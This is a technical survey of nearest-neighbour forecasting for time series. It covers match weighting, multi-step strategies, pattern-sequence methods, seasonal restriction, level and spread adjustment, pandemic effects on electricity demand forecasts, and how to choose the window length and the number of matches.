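The weights are 0.75 and 0.25 for two matches, and 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three. Rank weights don't depend on how much closer the best match is than the next one.

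The Nottingham software can weight each candidate by 1/d², where d is its distance from the matching window. In the example, A's weight is 1/6, B's is 1/49 and C's is 1/9. The formula fails if a candidate is identical to the matching window, because d is then zero, so the software uses that candidate alone. This could be a problem when the data are small whole numbers, such as daily sales of a slow-moving product, because exact matches are then common and mean little.

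Dudek gives a formula with an adjustable setting p between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 − (1 − p) × d / (distance of the farthest match kept)

At p = 1 all weights are equal. At p = 0 the farthest match gets no weight, so the forecast uses only k − 1 matches. He also multiplies each weight by a confidence score for that pair of days. Unusual days score low, so a day with a strike or storm has less influence even when it matches well.

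Kernel weights fall smoothly with distance, so a forecast can use every candidate in the record without choosing k. *OFTER* (2023) describes one version, the generalised regression neural network, which despite its name is a weighted average of all past cases. A bandwidth controls how fast the weights fall. Dudek compares a Gaussian curve for the weights, which makes distant candidates almost irrelevant, with a Cauchy curve, which leaves them more influence. *Nearest Neighbor Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) uses weights proportional to exp(−d²/T) for the k closest matches. Raising the temperature T evens out the weights and keeps the forecast from depending too heavily on one match.

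The table shows how much the weights change Saturday's forecast.

| Weights | Two closest (A and C) | Two with the right weekday (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 72.5 | 94.0 |
| Rank | 81.3 | 92.0 |
| 1/d² | 76.0 | 90.9 |
| exp(−d²/T) with T = 10 | 75.1 | 90.1 |

Weighting helps a little with A and C, but it can't fix the main problem. C is close to the matching window, so any weights based on distance give it some influence. With T = 1 the forecast from A and C rises to 88.3, but only because A then has 95% of the weight, which gives up most of the benefit of averaging.

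### Forecasting several steps ahead

Suppose the bank also needs to forecast Sunday's withdrawals. *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes three main ways to produce this longer forecast.

A *recursive* forecast predicts one step, adds the prediction to the end of the series as if it had been observed, and searches again. After forecasting 94 for Saturday, the bank would look for stretches that resemble 50, 64, 94. ARIMA and exponential smoothing also forecast recursively. However, errors in earlier predictions affect later searches. If the bank had forecast 72.5 instead, it would next search for 50, 64, 72.5, a pattern that may never have occurred from a Thursday to a Saturday. Once the forecast is more than w steps ahead, the window contains only predictions.

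A *direct* forecast predicts each step separately. The bank runs one search to predict Saturday and another to predict Sunday, both using the observed values from Wednesday to Friday. Errors can't accumulate from step to step, but neighbouring forecasts may not fit together, because one may be based on mild days and the next on cold ones. Ben Taieb and colleagues warn that this can produce a broken forecast curve for a series with a smooth trend.

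A *whole-vector* forecast searches once and averages the data that followed each match. The bank would average the Saturdays after A and B, then the Sundays. Each match contributes an unbroken stretch of real data, so the forecast preserves the relationship between Saturday and Sunday. Researchers usually call this MIMO, for multiple input, multiple output. Its weakness is that it uses the same matches for the whole horizon, even though the best match for tomorrow may be a poor one for three weeks from now.

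Direct and whole-vector kNN forecasts are identical if the forecaster uses the same candidates, window, distance and k for every step ahead, because every search then finds the same matches.

There are also two mixed strategies, DirRec and DIRMO. DirRec uses a separate model for each step but adds the earlier predictions to its inputs, so the window grows with each step. DIRMO splits the horizon into blocks and makes a whole-vector forecast for each. For example, a 56-day forecast could be split into eight one-week blocks.

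Earlier studies disagreed about which strategy was best, so Ben Taieb and colleagues compared all five on 111 series of daily cash withdrawals in England from the NN5 forecasting competition. They used a local method related to kNN throughout. The strategies that predict several values at once did best. This is a good reason to start with whole-vector forecasts for similar daily data, and they also take less computing than separate searches.

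### Searching for a sequence of labels

*Pattern-sequence forecasting*, or PSF, compares types of day instead of individual values. The method goes back to 2008, according to *PSF*, a paper on software for it. Martínez-Álvarez, Troncoso and colleagues, in *Energy Time Series Forecasting Based on Pattern Sequence Similarity*, describe an improved version for hourly electricity prices and demand:

1. Divide each day's 24 values by that day's mean, so that days with the same shape look alike whatever their level.
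2. Sort the days into groups with k-means, a procedure that places each day in the group whose average curve is closest.
3. Replace each day by the label of its group.
4. Take the labels of the latest W days and find every earlier place where the same sequence occurs.
5. If there is none, drop the oldest label and search again.
6. Average the actual values of the days that followed the matching sequences.

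To forecast further ahead, the forecaster adds the predicted day to the record, sorts the days into groups again and repeats the search. The forecaster chooses the number of groups by a vote among three standard measures of how compact and well separated the groups are, and chooses the length W by trying values of up to ten days on a year of training data. The best lengths ranged from two to six days for prices and demand in Spain, New York and Australia.

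Labels make the search fast and keep small differences between days from affecting it. They also discard information, and whether enough remains to make a good forecast depends on W. Suppose working days are labelled 1, Saturdays 2 and Sundays 3, so that a normal week is 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3. On Friday night with W = 3, the forecaster searches for 1, 1, 1. This sequence can end on a Wednesday, a Thursday or a Friday, so only a third of the matches are followed by a Saturday. With W = 5, the sequence can end only on a Friday, so every match is followed by a Saturday.

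A holiday can make even the longer search match the wrong days. If Wednesday was a holiday with a Sunday-like curve, the latest five labels are 1, 1, 3, 1, 1. If the record has no such sequence, the forecaster shortens it until it finds a match. The sequence 3, 1, 1 occurs every week from Sunday to Tuesday, so the forecast for Saturday would be an average of Wednesdays.

The results for PSF conflict. Martínez-Álvarez and colleagues forecast Spanish demand from June to November 2001 with an average error of 1.89% of mean demand, against 2.30% in an earlier study that used kNN. Martins and colleagues tested a software version of PSF on Portuguese demand in 2017 and found a MAPE of 7.3% to 20.2%, depending on the month. Copying the previous day was more accurate in all 12 months, with a MAPE of 5.1% to 8.1%. One possible reason is that PSF removes the level before sorting the days but averages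 the original values at the end, so the forecast includes the levels of old days. The gap from the Spanish result is large enough that the software's settings may also have contributed. Pérez Chacón, Asencio Cortés and colleagues (2020), in *Big data time series forecasting based on pattern sequence similarity*, have since proposed a version for very large data sets that they report is also more accurate.

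Martins and colleagues kept the label search but added the calendar and the weather. Their method accepts a matching sequence only if the day after it is of the same type as the target day, with separate types for each weekday, ordinary holidays, Christmas, New Year and Carnival. From the remaining days it keeps the 20% with the most similar temperatures. The monthly MAPE fell to between 2.7% and 5.1%. However, the method used the temperatures that actually occurred on the target day, which a real forecaster would not have. It also measured the similarity of days differently from PSF, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from matching the type of day.

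### Restricting the search to the same season

*A specialized lazy learner for time series forecasting* (Martínez, Frías and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of the weekday by comparing two versions of kNN that were otherwise identical. One could use any earlier stretch, and the other only stretches whose next day fell on the weekday being forecast. Both used Euclidean distance, equal weights and recursive forecasts. They forecast 56 days ahead on the 111 cash machine series that Ben Taieb and colleagues used, each with two years of daily data.

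They tried windows of 1, 7 and 14 days and every k from 1 to 10. The table gives the average sMAPE, in per cent, for some of these settings.

| Window | Candidates | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | All | 49.04 | 40.27 | 39.04 | 38.77 |
| 1 day | Same weekday | 32.87 | 26.32 | 24.60 | 24.14 |
| 7 days | All | 31.55 | 25.33 | 23.61 | 23.60 |
| 7 days | Same weekday | 30.16 | 23.56 | 22.56 | 22.51 |
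| 14 days | All | 32.19 | 24.77 | 23.39 | 22.71 |
| 14 days | Same weekday | 31.28 | 24.02 | 22.93 | 22.12 |

Restricting the candidates reduced the error at all 30 settings, so the direction of the effect is clear. But the 30 comparisons all use the same series and the same 56 days, which makes them much weaker evidence than 30 independent tests.

The gain is largest with a one-day window because the forecasts are recursive. With k = 1, the first forecast is a value copied from the record. The next search finds that same value in the record, at a distance of zero, so the second forecast is the value from the day after it. The forecast continues to copy the record day by day unless two days have exactly the same value or the copying reaches the end of the data. If the first match is on the wrong weekday, all 56 days are probably wrong in the same way. The restricted search also copies a single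 stretch, but one that starts on the right weekday.

A window of a week or more contains the weekly pattern, so most of its matches already line up with the right weekday. Restricting the candidates then lowers the error by only about half a point to three points. Averaging more matches helps more. With a seven-day window and all candidates, averaging five matches instead of one lowers the error by almost eight points, while restricting the candidates and still using one match lowers it by 1.4 points.

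In *Dealing with seasonality by narrowing the training set in time series forecasting* (2018), Martínez, Frías Bustamante and colleagues developed the idea into a general method with a separate kNN forecaster for each season. For monthly data, one forecaster would learn only from Januaries, another only from Februaries, and so on. They report that this improved on classical approaches and suggest that other machine learning methods could use the same strategy.

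Restricting the search improves the forecasts even though the matches are less close. Dudek found this in the Polish data, using the five nearest neighbours of each day. Limiting the search to the same weekday raised the average distance to the neighbours from 0.13 to 0.16, because some of the closest days were excluded, but it lowered the average distance between the days that followed from 0.53 to 0.38. A forecaster who chose between the two searches by how closely the windows matched would therefore choose the wrong one.

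Restricting the search leaves fewer candidates. Cutting hourly data into days already restricts it, because that rules out stretches that start at other hours. Three years of hourly data contain 26,233 candidates for a 24-hour window and a 24-hour horizon, but only 1,094 of them start at midnight, and about 156 of those fall on any given weekday. Two years of daily data have about 104 candidates for each weekday. With ten years of monthly data, restricting the search to the right month leaves about ten candidates. At k = 9, the forecast would then be little more than the average of that month over all years, and the search would add almost nothing to calendar copying.

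An experiment by Tajmouati and colleagues gives some idea of which candidates a forecaster can drop. To save computing time when forecasting H months ahead, they tried keeping only candidates that lie a multiple of H months before the present, using 338 months of US retail and food sales. With H = 6, one candidate in six remains, including one in the right calendar month every year. With H = 7, one in seven remains, but only one every seven years is in the right month, because the smallest common multiple of 7 and 12 is 84.

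| Months ahead (H) | Right-month candidates kept | MAPE, all candidates | MAPE, reduced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Every year | 1.61% | 1.62% |
| 4 | Every year | 1.46% | 1.49% |
| 6 | Every year | 1.69% | 1.70% |
| 8 | Every 2 years | 1.65% | 1.74% |
| 9 | Every 3 years | 1.37% | 1.59% |
| 5 | Every 5 years | 1.64% | 1.97% |
| 10 | Every 5 years | 1.51% | 2.02% |
| 7 | Every 7 years | 1.29% | 2.37% |

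Discarding five sixths of the candidates barely affected the forecasts as long as the right months remained, but the forecasts got worse as those months became rarer. The figures are rough because some rest on as few as 11 test periods, and Tajmouati and colleagues chose w and k on those same periods. British milk production did not show this pattern. The reduced set gave a higher MAPE at seven months (2.90% instead of 2.66%) but a lower one at ten (2.73% instead of 3.07%).

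When a strict rule leaves too few candidates, the forecaster can pool seasons with similar shapes. In Poland, the curves for Tuesday to Friday are similar, so a forecast for Thursday could also draw on Wednesdays and Fridays, which would triple the number of candidates.

*The R Package knnwtsim* (Trupiano, 2021) replaces the strict rule with a score. Each earlier observation scores higher if it is recent, is near the target's place in the cycle, and has similar outside conditions, such as holidays. The software tries random weights for these three parts and keeps those with the lowest error on a test stretch. The forecast is the average of the k highest-scoring observations. The score treats December and January as adjacent, which suits a yearly cycle. It suits a weekly cycle less well, because it treats Friday as closer to Saturday than to Monday, although in most demand data Friday is more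 like Monday.

The forecaster can also remove the seasonal pattern before the search and add it back to the forecast. A Tuesday can then match a Friday, so no candidates are lost. Ben Taieb and colleagues found that this improved accuracy on the cash machine series with every strategy they tried.

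## Adjusting a past pattern to the current level and spread

A plain nearest-neighbour forecast is an average of values that have already occurred. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the average lies between the lowest and highest of those values, so on a growing series the forecast is too low. If a company's yearly peak electricity demand grows by 5% a year and the last three peaks were 105, 110.3 and 115.8 megawatts, the next will be about 121.6. Averaging the three gives 110.3, which is 9% too low, and even copying the highest gives a forecast 5% too low.

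A trend also makes a search by Euclidean distance less reliable, because a mild week this year may match a cold week from several years ago, when demand was lower overall.

### Removing the level and spread

The remedy is to store each past stretch relative to its own level and apply the current level to the forecast at the end. In the formulas below, m and s are the mean and spread of the matched window, M and S are the mean and spread of the latest window, and y is the value that followed the match. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean.

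In the example, the matched week had a mean of 100 and a spread of 10, and the next value was 130. The current week has a mean of 120 and a spread of 20.

| Adjustment | Stored pattern p | Forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | y | p | 130 |
| Subtract the mean | y − m | p + M | 30 + 120 = 150 |
| Divide by the mean | y / m | p × M | 1.3 × 120 = 156 |
| Standardise | (y − m) / s | p × S + M | 3 × 20 + 120 = 180 |

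Subtracting the mean suits a series whose swings stay the same size in megawatts as its level rises. Dividing by the mean suits a series whose swings grow in proportion to the level, but it fails when the mean is close to zero. Standardising allows the level and the swings to change independently, but it is risky when the matched window is almost flat, because dividing by a tiny spread turns noise into a large pattern.

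The forecaster can also difference the series, as ARIMA does, and store the changes. If the matched week ended at 105 and the next value was 130, the change was +25. If the current week ended at 126, the forecast is 126 + 25 = 151. For later steps the forecaster adds up the changes, so an error in the first step shifts all later forecasts. Seasonal differencing avoids this within the first cycle by storing y(t) − y(t − L) and adding that difference to the corresponding value from the latest cycle.

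Another option is to fit a trend line or smooth curve, subtract it from the whole record, search what remains and add the trend back:

forecast = (y − trend at the time of y) + trend at the target date

This requires extending the trend into the future, so the forecast is only as good as that extension.

### Scaling or standardising

Dividing by the mean and standardising give the same forecast when the spread has grown by the same percentage as the mean. In the example, the current spread would then be 12, and both methods would forecast 156. The forecasts of 156 and 180 differ only because the spread doubled while the mean rose by 20%.

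The forecaster therefore needs to know whether the larger spread will last. One unusual day can double a week's spread, in which case 180 is probably too high. Past weeks can help to settle this. Standardising is right if earlier weeks with a large spread were usually followed by values unusually far from the mean, but 156 is the better forecast if the swings usually returned to normal the week after.

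It also helps to compare how the level and the spread have changed over the years. Dudek fitted straight lines to both for Polish demand from 2002 to 2004. Over the three years, the line for the level rises by about 7% and the line for the spread within a week rises by about 20%. Because the spread grew faster than the level, dividing by the mean would make the swings of an old match too small.

For standardised curves, Dudek found a correlation of 0.67 between the distance separating two days and the distance separating the days that followed them. The table compares this correlation with those for other ways of storing the days.

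| Pattern | All pairs of days | Five closest days on the same weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Divided by the day's mean | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Divided by the same hour a day earlier | 0.24 | 0.37 |

This favours standardising for Polish demand. But a correlation between distances doesn't measure forecast error in gigawatts. Dudek advises choosing the pattern by cross-validation, which means forecasting parts of the record that the method has not used. In the example, the forecaster would use both methods to forecast many past weeks and keep the one with the smaller error.

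### Encoding, averaging and decoding

Dudek (2016), in *Pattern-Based Local Linear Regression Models for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, sets out the full procedure for daily curves:

1. Encode each past day by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread. This gives the input pattern.
2. Encode the day that followed using the mean and spread of the *first* day. This gives the output pattern.
3. Encode the latest day and find the past days with the closest input patterns.
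4. Combine their output patterns into one.
5. Decode the result by multiplying it by the latest day's spread and adding the latest day's mean.

He measures the spread as the square root of the sum of squared deviations from the mean. This is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, which cancels out in decoding. In step 4 he fits a small regression to the 12 closest days, but the same encoding works with a simple average.

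Suppose the example above has a second match, with a mean of 90 and a spread of 15, followed by 129. Its output pattern is (129 − 90)/15 = 2.6, and the first match's is 3. The average is 2.8, so the forecast is 2.8 × 20 + 120 = 176. Averaging the raw values would give 129.5.

The second step uses the first day's mean and spread because the forecaster will not know tomorrow's when decoding the forecast. As a result, the output patterns also contain the usual change in level from one day to the next. Monday patterns are high because they are measured against Sunday's low mean, and Saturday and Sunday patterns are low. Averaging a Monday pattern with a Tuesday pattern would give the wrong level for both days, so Dudek uses only matches from the same weekday. He leaves out public holidays.

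### Taking the level from the latest data or forecasting it

Decoding with the latest mean and spread is simple, but it assumes that the level will change as it did after the matches. Suppose a country's electricity demand has fallen by 5% every year. The average output pattern then contains a 5% fall, so if the latest year's mean is 80, the forecast for the next year averages 76. If demand instead recovers by 3% to 82.4, the forecast is about 8% too low.

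Dudek and Pełka (2021), in *Pattern similarity-based machine learning methods for mid-term load forecasting*, found this problem in monthly demand for several countries, including Belgium, Italy, Denmark and Ireland. As an alternative, they encoded each following year with its own mean and spread, so that the output pattern contained only that year's shape. They then forecast the coming year's mean and spread separately with ARIMA or exponential smoothing.

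The version with exponential smoothing was the most accurate and least biased across 35 countries. Nearest-neighbour forecasts with equal weights were too high by an average of 1.96% when decoded with the latest level, 1.76% with ARIMA and 1.26% with exponential smoothing. But in Austria, Bulgaria and Spain, poor forecasts of the level or spread made the results worse than using the latest values.

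Forecasting the level separately doesn't predict a reversal that hasn't begun. British demand fell from 2010 to 2013 but unexpectedly rose in 2014, and all the models Dudek and Pełka tested underestimated it. Bad data can also distort the level. Montenegro's recorded demand for March and April 2013 was about twice the normal figure. If the other ten months were normal, those two would raise the year's mean by about a sixth and its spread by much more. All the models forecast this series poorly, with errors above 25%.

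The forecaster also has to measure the level over a suitable period. The mean of one January week includes the winter peak, so it is a poor estimate of the level in July. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports total errors across 24 European countries of 40.7 gigawatts when year-ahead forecasts repeated the latest week, and 20.5 gigawatts when they copied the previous year.

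### When the shape changes

Adjusting the level and spread lets a forecast go beyond the range of past values, but the forecast still combines past shapes, so the adjustment can't produce a suitable shape if the record contains none. Shapes normally change slowly. In the Polish data, Dudek found that the distance between the daily curves of 2009 and those of earlier years grew by an average of 9.6% for each year further back. But during the lockdowns of 2020, both the level and the shape of demand changed within days.

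*Changes in electricity demand pattern in Europe due to COVID-19 shutdowns* (2020) separates three kinds of break: a change in the overall level, a change at certain hours of the day and a change at certain hours of the week. Only the first is purely a change of level, and even then the forecast takes time to adjust. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang and Wang, 2021) cites a 14% fall in demand in Ontario in April 2020. If demand fell by that much overnight and the forecaster took the level from the last seven days, the first forecast would be 16% too high. After three days at the new level, the seven-day mean would have fallen by 6%, and the forecast would still be 9% too high. The error would disappear after a week. A shorter averaging period would adapt faster, but it would also react to ordinary differences between weekdays.

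Italy's lockdown at first looked like a change of this kind. In slides from March 2020, the American electricity research institute EPRI (2020) reported that the daily curves had kept much the same shape at a lower level, though there were some signs of lower morning peaks in the last few days.

In Texas, the shape of the daily demand curve changed. According to *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, weekly energy use in April 2020 was 4% to 5% below normal for the weather, but demand between 6 and 10 a.m. was 6% to 10% below. Lowering an old curve by 4.5% at every hour would still leave the morning forecast about 2% to 6% too high.

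Seasonal models of all kinds became less accurate during the pandemic. The average error of the Italian grid operator's own forecasts was roughly four times its normal size, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). *The Accuracy of Predictive Analytics in Forecasting Emergency Department Volume* reports that the MAPE of a seasonal form of exponential smoothing rose from 2.36% before the pandemic to 8.92% during it.

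The most detailed results come from France. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) found that the daily demand curves had become more like a Saturday's. Its main model is a generalised additive model, which adds up separate effects of the calendar, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier. The table gives the MAPE.

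| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| Additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Additive model, every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Additive model with Italy's correction | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Additive model with rapid updating | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
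| Weighted combination with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

None of these methods searches for similar days, but the reason the additive model failed also applies to such searches. The model had learned how demand normally changes from one day to the next, including the jump from Sunday to Monday. When Obst and colleagues retrained it on lockdown data, the weight on the previous day's demand fell for working days, most of all for Mondays, and rose for Saturdays. A matching method that adjusts a past pattern to Sunday's level would have added the same outdated jump to its forecast for Monday.

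Updating the model quickly helped most. Obst and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which revises the model's weights after each new observation, and allowed the weights to change sharply when the lockdown began. The correction from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, reduced the root mean squared error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts in the first two days. Italian demand later recovered faster than French demand, and the correction then made the forecasts worse.

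Treating every day as a Saturday gave forecasts that were too low and less accurate than the ordinary model's. Including them still improved the combined forecast in the first month, because the other forecasts were too high. Saturdays seem to have had roughly the right shape but the wrong level. A matching method could correct the level by scaling Saturday patterns to the latest days, although Obst and colleagues did not test this.

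Wang and Wang tried a similar idea in New York, where the stay-at-home order began on 22 March 2020. They trained three neural networks on all earlier days and then only on earlier weekends. The table gives the MAPE of their day-ahead forecasts, with ten weeks of data after the order.

| Network | Before the order | After it, trained on all days | After it, trained on weekends |
|---|---|---|---|
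| Fully connected | 2.97% | 4.48% | 4.04% |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 3.22% | 5.32% | 3.85% |
| GRU (recurrent) | 2.78% | 4.85% | 4.13% |

Using only weekends reversed about 30% to 70% of the rise in error. A matching method can do the equivalent by letting a lockdown Tuesday match earlier Saturdays and Sundays. Lockdown weekends would need other matches, since EPRI Journal (2021) reports that they often looked like holidays in many regions with strict lockdowns.

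The lockdown weeks also cause errors later, because they remain in the record. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting* (2021) gives the disrupted yearly cycle as one reason forecasting was still difficult months afterwards. Copying the pattern from 52 weeks earlier would use April 2020 to forecast April 2021. Copying it from 104 weeks earlier and scaling it to current demand avoids this.

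Forecasting the level separately can prolong the effect of a temporary drop. The main model in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* estimates the level by exponential smoothing and holds the last estimate constant for the year ahead, so a forecast made during a lockdown carries the low level of demand through the whole year. In tests on data that included the pandemic, removing the smoothed level and its seasonal counterpart reduced the error in 16 of the 24 countries.

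## Choosing the length of the matching window and the number of matches

A forecaster who searches a record for similar stretches has to choose the length of the matching window, w, and the number of matches to combine, k. The best w and k depend on each other and on how much of the record the forecaster searches.

The matching window is easy to confuse with two other lengths. The *search span* is the part of the record that the forecaster searches for matches, such as the last three years. The lookback, S, is the number of values that a neural or pretrained model receives as input. Zhang and Gilpin (2025) used all three in *Context Parroting*, which compared pretrained models with a simple copying method on simulated chaotic series. Chronos, one of the pretrained models, had a lookback of 512 values, the most it could use. In one test, the copying method had a matching window of only 5 values.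 It searched the rest of the series it was given, which was its search span, for the single closest match and repeated the values that had followed it.

A model's lookback corresponds to the search span, because the model can only reuse patterns inside it. A lookback of 512 hourly values covers about three weeks, so it excludes the same season last year.

Lengthening the search span adds candidates, so the closest match gets closer or stays the same distance away. With Euclidean distance, lengthening the window moves each candidate farther away or leaves its distance unchanged, because every extra value adds another squared difference.

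### Windows that are too short or too long

Suppose electricity demand is 500 megawatts at 9 a.m. and 502 megawatts at 10 p.m. With a window of one value, these two hours match closely, even though demand is rising in the morning and falling at night. Adding the value from three hours earlier separates them, because demand was 380 megawatts at 6 a.m. and 560 at 7 p.m.

With a 24-hour window, matches will have the right time of day but may fall on the wrong weekday, since Thursday's and Friday's curves can look alike. A week-long window solves this. Restricting the candidates to the right weekday also solves it and allows a shorter window.

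A long window has few close matches. The usual way to show this is to treat each window as a point in space, with one dimension for each value. Suppose that every value lies between 0 and 1 and that the points are spread evenly. In p dimensions, a cube with edge e has volume e^p, so it holds that fraction of the points. To hold a fraction r, the cube needs the edge

e = r^(1/p)

Bourel (2019) calculates in *Curse of dimensionality* that, with ten dimensions, a cube holding 1% of the points must span 63% of the range of every value. The table extends the calculation to other windows. Its last column corresponds to taking about 10 neighbours from 10,000 points, an example in lecture notes from the German university FAU.

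| Values in the window | Edge that holds 1% of points | Edge that holds 0.1% of points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 168 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The closest 1% of candidates differ from the matching window by a modest amount when it has three values, but may differ by most of the range when it has 24. Using fewer matches hardly helps, since keeping a tenth as many only shrinks the edge of the hypercube that contains them from 0.83 to 0.75 of the range. As Bourel notes, averaging fewer observations also makes the result more variable.

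*Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government site climate.gov, cites a 1994 calculation by the meteorologist van den Dool. He found that it would take about 10³⁰ years to observe two atmospheric flow patterns that match to within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. The article also identifies the lack of close matches as the main problem in forecasting El Niño from past cases. The six cases chosen for one forecast had later developed in widely different ways.

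A simplified version of van den Dool's calculation, which Platzer, Yiou and colleagues (2021), in *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*, restate, applies to any series. Let α be the chance that one value in a randomly chosen stretch is close enough to the corresponding value in the matching window. If D values vary independently, the chance that all of them are close enough is α^D. The chance that none of N stretches matches is then (1 − α^D)^N. Setting this to 5%, so that the search has a 95% chance of success, gives approximately

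N = 3 / α^D

If α is 0.1, a three-value window needs 3,000 stretches, or about eight years of data at one stretch a day. A six-value window needs three million, or more than 8,000 years of data.

Fortunately, the values in a real window depend on one another. A cold day raises demand at almost every hour, so a daily curve can't vary in 24 separate ways. The important number is the *effective dimension*, roughly the number of independent ways in which the stretches differ. *The prediction of future from the past* concludes that the effective number of degrees of freedom mainly limits this kind of forecasting. Platzer and colleagues estimated the effective dimension of hourly winds off Brittany. Each hour's wind field contained 16,380 numbers (two wind components at 8,190 points), but its effective dimension was usually between 7 and 19, averaging about 13.

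The forecaster can also compress a long window. Tan and colleagues describe a method that calculates how the values in all windows of a given length vary together, then finds the few combinations, called principal components, that account for most of the variation. Comparing four or five of these components instead of 168 hourly values keeps the main features of a week and discards much of the noise. It may also discard a feature that has little effect on the overall variation but is useful for the forecast, such as an early sign of a change in the weather.

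### Ways to set the window

The simplest window length is one full seasonal period. It covers every position in the cycle once, so the forecaster can distinguish a high overall level from a seasonal peak. Dudek and Pełka call this the natural choice for monthly electricity demand, at 12 months, but they tried every length from 3 to 24 months for each country. For hourly data, the two natural choices are 24 hours (one day) and 168 hours (one week).

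**Partial autocorrelation.** The window can also consist of selected lags instead of an unbroken stretch. Partial autocorrelation measures how strongly a value is related to the value d steps earlier, after removing what the lags in between explain. If each value is 0.8 times the previous one plus noise, the ordinary autocorrelations at lags 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51. The partial autocorrelations are 0.8, 0 and 0, because lags 2 and 3 add no information beyond lag 1. The forecaster keeps only the lags whose partial autocorrelation is clearly different from zero.

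The usual cut-off for partial autocorrelations is about 2/√n for a record of n values. With 132 months of data, it is 0.17, so only fairly strong relationships pass. With three years of hourly data, it is 0.012, and many lags may pass, including some that hardly affect the forecast. A nearest-neighbour search gives all these lags equal influence on the distance, whereas a regression can give the weak ones small weights. For a long record, it is better to keep the lags with the five or ten largest partial autocorrelations than every lag above the cut-off. Partial autocorrelation also captures only linear relationships.

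**False nearest neighbours.** Researchers who study chaos choose the window by checking whether close matches stay close when they add another value. Tan and colleagues describe the test:

1. Choose a spacing between the values, and start with a window of two values.
2. For each window in the record, find the closest other window, leaving out those that are close in time.
3. Add one more earlier value to both windows.
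4. Divide the difference between the two added values by the original distance. If the result is above about 15, the match was a false neighbour. It was also false if the added values differ by more than twice the standard deviation of the series.
5. Lengthen the windows by one value and repeat until almost no false neighbours remain.

In the example above, demand at 9 a.m. and 10 p.m. differed by 2 megawatts, but demand three hours before those times differed by 180. The ratio is 180/2 = 90, so the match was false. If demand on another day was 504 megawatts at 9 a.m. and 390 at 6 a.m., the differences are 4 and 10 megawatts, so the ratio is 10/4 = 2.5 and the match passes.

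Tan and colleagues list several rules for choosing the spacing between values, including a quarter of the period and the first lag at which the autocorrelation reaches zero. For a smooth daily cycle, both of these give six hours, since the autocorrelation at a lag of d hours is cos(2πd/24), which first reaches zero at d = 6. Four values at this spacing describe the whole day.

A single spacing can't work well for two cycles. A quarter of a week is 42 hours, so a window that ends at noon would contain values from noon, 6 p.m., midnight and 6 a.m. on different days. A difference between them could come from the time of day or from the weekday. Tan and colleagues recommend considering unequal lags when a series has several time scales. For hourly demand, these might be 0, 6, 12, 24 and 168 hours before the latest value. They also describe procedures that choose such lags one at a time. A method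 by Garcia and Almeida tries each possible lag and calculates the share of neighbours whose distance grows more than tenfold one step later. It keeps the first lag at which this share reaches a minimum, then looks for another.

These tests suit clean data from a physical system better than electricity or sales data. In a long record, the closest match to a very short window may differ from it by only 0.1 megawatts. Ordinary noise of 2 megawatts in the value added to the window then gives a ratio of 20, and the test counts a good match as false. A window that passes the test is long enough to distinguish different situations, but the record may still contain too few close matches for it.

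Zhang and Gilpin found that the accuracy of their copying method was not sensitive to the window length. However, their main test used 135 simulated chaotic systems, each governed by a few equations and free of calendar effects, so a few consecutive values largely determine what happens next. A few values may not be enough for a series with calendar effects. For example, the last few hours of a Friday's demand do not reliably indicate that the next day is a Saturday.

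**Testing on past data.** The most direct way to choose w is to forecast parts of the record with several window lengths and compare the errors. Pattern-sequence forecasting uses this method to set the number of day labels to match. The forecaster must usually choose w and k together, because a longer window changes how quickly the quality of the matches declines as k increases.

Tajmouati and colleagues set out two such schemes for monthly data. Both cut the end of the record into test periods as long as the forecast. For a ten-month forecast, the last ten months are the first test period, the ten months before that are the second, and so on. The program forecasts each period using only earlier data and calculates the MAPE, then averages the MAPEs over all the periods. It does this for every combination of w and k up to a limit and keeps the combination with the lowest average.

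In the full scheme, the window can have any length up to 15 months, and the search compares it with every earlier stretch. The fast scheme searches only the reduced set of candidates described earlier. It also requires the window length w to be a multiple of the forecast length, so for a ten-month forecast, w can be 10, 20 or 30 months but not 12. Both schemes allow up to ten matches. The table shows some results for British milk production.

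| Months ahead | Test periods | w, full scheme (months) | k, full scheme | Seconds, full scheme | Seconds, fast scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 | 15 | 10 | 4,164 | 4,164 |
| 4 | 31 | 9 | 6 | 1,248 | 652 |
| 7 | 18 | 12 | 2 | 845 | 442 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 780 | 422 |
| 9 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 719 | 401 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 10 | 701 | 395 |

Over all ten horizons, the full scheme took an average of 24 minutes and the fast scheme took 16. For US retail sales, the averages were 14 and 8 minutes. The two schemes are identical when forecasting one month ahead.

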